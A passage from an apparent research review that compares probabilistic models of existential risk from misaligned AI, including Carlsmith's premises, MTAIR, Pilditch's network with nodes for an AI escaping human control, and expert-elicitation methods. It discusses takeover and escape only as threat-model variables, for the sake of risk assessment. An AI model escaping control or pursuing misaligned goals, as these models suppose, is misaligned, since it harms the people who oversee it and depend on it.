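| 20 | 1,048,576 |

The four-node example needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 numbers, compared with 15 for the full list of 16 combinations (the probabilities sum to one, so the last follows from the others). If each of Carlsmith's six premises could depend on all the earlier ones, the network would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. His product uses six of these, the entry in each table where every earlier premise is true. The chain needs fewer numbers because it leaves out the other 57, which cover futures in which an earlier premise failed, including all the omitted routes.

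*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) is recent work on ways to shrink the tables. A common shortcut, called noisy-OR, assumes that each parent can cause the outcome independently of the others, so ten parents need about ten numbers instead of 1,024. But it can't represent causes that are much worse together than apart. In the four-node example, hard alignment and a failed response each give a 5% chance of catastrophe alone and a 60% chance together, but noisy-OR would put the chance with both at about 9%.

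### From a map of disagreements to a model

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram that looks like a network but has no probabilities. Its boxes contain disputed questions, such as whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, whether the first general AI will act like a single goal-directed agent, and whether small problems could build up into a catastrophe. Arrows connect the answers to scenarios and research approaches. The paper describes these arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations", so nobody can calculate a risk from them.

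The map's creators also left out premises that AI safety researchers mostly agree on, including the orthogonality thesis. That makes sense in a map of disagreements, but it means the map isn't a complete argument. A commenter noted that it also omits misuse and the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. When another commenter asked why one of the arrows was there, one of the creators replied that, a few months later, they couldn't be certain of the original reason.

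Cottier and others then tried to build a version that could calculate. Clarke, Cottier, Englander and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describe a model with these modules:

- analogies and general prior beliefs about AI;
- the technologies that could lead to high-level machine intelligence;
- how abilities would advance after that, including self-improvement and sudden jumps;
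- whether training produces mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own;
- how much different kinds of safety research would help;
- the ways in which AI could fail or take over.

The team built it in Analytica, a program for decision models. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes one demonstration that used Carlsmith's argument as its "inside view" and weighed it against a more general outside view.

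Experts were supposed to supply the probabilities. In a field where people agree on the structure, modellers can ask experts to check the arrows, collect a probability distribution for each node, and run the model many times. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by the project, explains why this wouldn't work yet. If researchers disagree about what a mesa-optimiser is, they are answering different questions when they estimate the probability that one will emerge.

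The team therefore began with a method from anthropology called pile sorting. Participants grouped cards with AI safety terms and explained their choices, which showed how they understood the terms. When the post appeared, the team had tested its methods only internally and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. The project's main achievement was the structure, and the 2022 report calls the software an "initial" implementation that can take in probability estimates.

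The post also proposes nodes for "meta-uncertainties", such as whether long-term forecasts are reliable at all and whether the model has the right structure. This handles general doubts well, because each doubt has its own node and is counted only once.

### Networks with numbers in them

Pilditch, in *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, filled in every probability table. Pilditch specialises in modelling complex inferences, not in AI, and entered the model in a forecasting competition run by the Future Fund. The model has 11 nodes. Pilditch groups some of them as a prosecutor might, into means (the AI has enough power), motive (its goals are misaligned) and opportunity (it can get around human control). Other nodes cover whether people can build the AI and whether they want to. For each of two dates, a computer drew every probability from a range 10,000 times. The average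 risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI was 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100.

The best part of the model is the node for incentives. Carlsmith gave strong incentives a probability of 80%. Pilditch keeps 80% when people can't see the danger, but lowers it to 1% when they can see that an AI has misaligned goals and will escape their control. With Pilditch's central figures for 2070, this cuts the risk almost in half compared with a fixed 80%.

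The network's 11 nodes need 73 probabilities, while a full list of the combinations of their states would need 2,047. Pilditch sets 43 of the 73 to zero on logical grounds, since an AI that nobody has built can't do anything, but some of these zeros are assumptions about the world. In the model, catastrophe is impossible unless the AI exists, is misaligned, can escape control and has enough power. A network can contain several routes to catastrophe, but this one requires all four conditions, as a chain of premises would.

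The answer also depends heavily on a few of the remaining numbers. Pilditch gives a 20% chance that the systems around an AI would offer it enough "levers" to cause a catastrophe, and recommends more research on this. The model's risk is proportional to that figure, so raising it to 80% would increase the 2070 estimate from 1.7% to nearly 7%.

Pilditch also seems to count the same doubt twice. He multiplies a 65% chance that the AI is feasible and affordable by a separate 65% chance that a workable design exists, which gives 42%. But Carlsmith's 65% already covered whether building such systems would be both possible and affordable. Counting the doubt once would raise the risk to about 2.6%.

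Pilditch argues that leaving out a cause produces errors, and gives an example in which an AI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if feasible, so the probability that someone builds it is 24%. Adding a node for incentives lowers this to 17%. But the figures in the larger network imply that a feasible AI has a 56% chance of being built, not 80%, and using 56% in the first calculation also gives 17%. Adding a node can help people notice that a number is wrong, but it can't change the answer if the numbers were already consistent.

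Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to turn written arguments into networks. The system first identifies the claims and the arrows between them, then looks for probabilities. From Carlsmith's report it produced 23 nodes and 29 arrows within minutes. When a text gives no probability, the system assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question with no other information. This default automates the habit of choosing middling numbers, which Soares worries about.

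To see how well people do the same job, Meyer had two people independently convert a different paper, on the risks of near-term AI. *AMTAIR: Design and Implementation*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, reports that the two agreed almost completely on the main claims and arrows, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix, explains that the converted paper gave few explicit probabilities, so both had to interpret phrases like "may intensify". Two people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the history of MTAIR, which also got much further with the structure than with the numbers.

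Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a 2026 map from the research programme AI Safety Camp. The map's assumptions feed into a final p(doom), so people can see how their answers affect it.

### Models of smaller disasters

Other recent models estimate harms that are easier to measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a danger such as cybercrime into scenarios and asks experts how much AI at different levels of ability would change the numbers in each scenario. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a 2026 post about the same kind of model, explains that each scenario combines how often somebody starts an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does. The result is an estimate such as an X% chance of more than $Y of damage in a year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for similar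 threats, whose nodes modellers would update as new data or expert opinions come in.

These models have an advantage over models that end in extinction, because cyberattacks happen every year and people can check some of the numbers. But they still depend on experts to estimate the effect of AI. A commenter asked whether it would be more accurate to ask experts for the total annual risk. Krys, one of the modellers, replied that narrow questions had worked better in their workshops, but that the method also depends on combining the answers reliably. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few experts know both AI and the field in which it might do harm. Participants discussed using language models in place of experts, but some were concerned that nobody had shown this to be valid.

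The October 2026 analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki describes a separate score for each kind of danger and deliberately calculates no probability. The score for autonomous misaligned AI depends on the AI's abilities, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic skill and degree of misalignment, and on how weak the safeguards are. The score for misuse omits autonomy, since a criminal can do great harm with a tool that never acts alone. Multiplying all the factors would wrongly make the danger zero whenever any one of them was zero. The scores are uncalibrated, so the equations show which factors to investigate but not how large the risk is.

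### What the arithmetic can hide

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe feedback, in which a communications failure slows repairs and the delay makes the failure worse. A Bayesian network can't contain a loop like that. Modellers can avoid the loop by copying each node for every year, with arrows only from earlier years to later ones, but a ten-node network covering 50 years then has 500 nodes. Pilditch's model changes its inputs from year to year but leaves out effects of one year on the next, such as a warning shot in 2035 that leads to a ban in 2036.

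Combining experts can also bring back the correlation problem that the network was supposed to handle. If modellers average the experts' answers at each node and then run the network, the result will be too low, for the same reason as when we averaged the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers step by step. The modellers should instead run each expert's network separately and average the results, or add a node for which expert's general view is right.

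A model can still help people agree on what to do. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California over old offshore oil platforms, involving oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen. After modellers set out the assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. People could inspect the platforms, but there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, as Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Lohn recommends tools for handling uncertainty that don't require probabilities.

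With so little evidence, a small network is easier to trust than a large one because readers can check every number. One compromise is to keep Carlsmith's six premises and add a single shared cause, such as whether society is generally competent. Each premise then needs two probabilities, one for a competent society and one for an incompetent one, and the cause needs its own, for a total of 13 numbers instead of six. This would capture much of the correlation between the premises if competence is the main thing they share, but the routes to catastrophe that the premises omit would still need a separate estimate.
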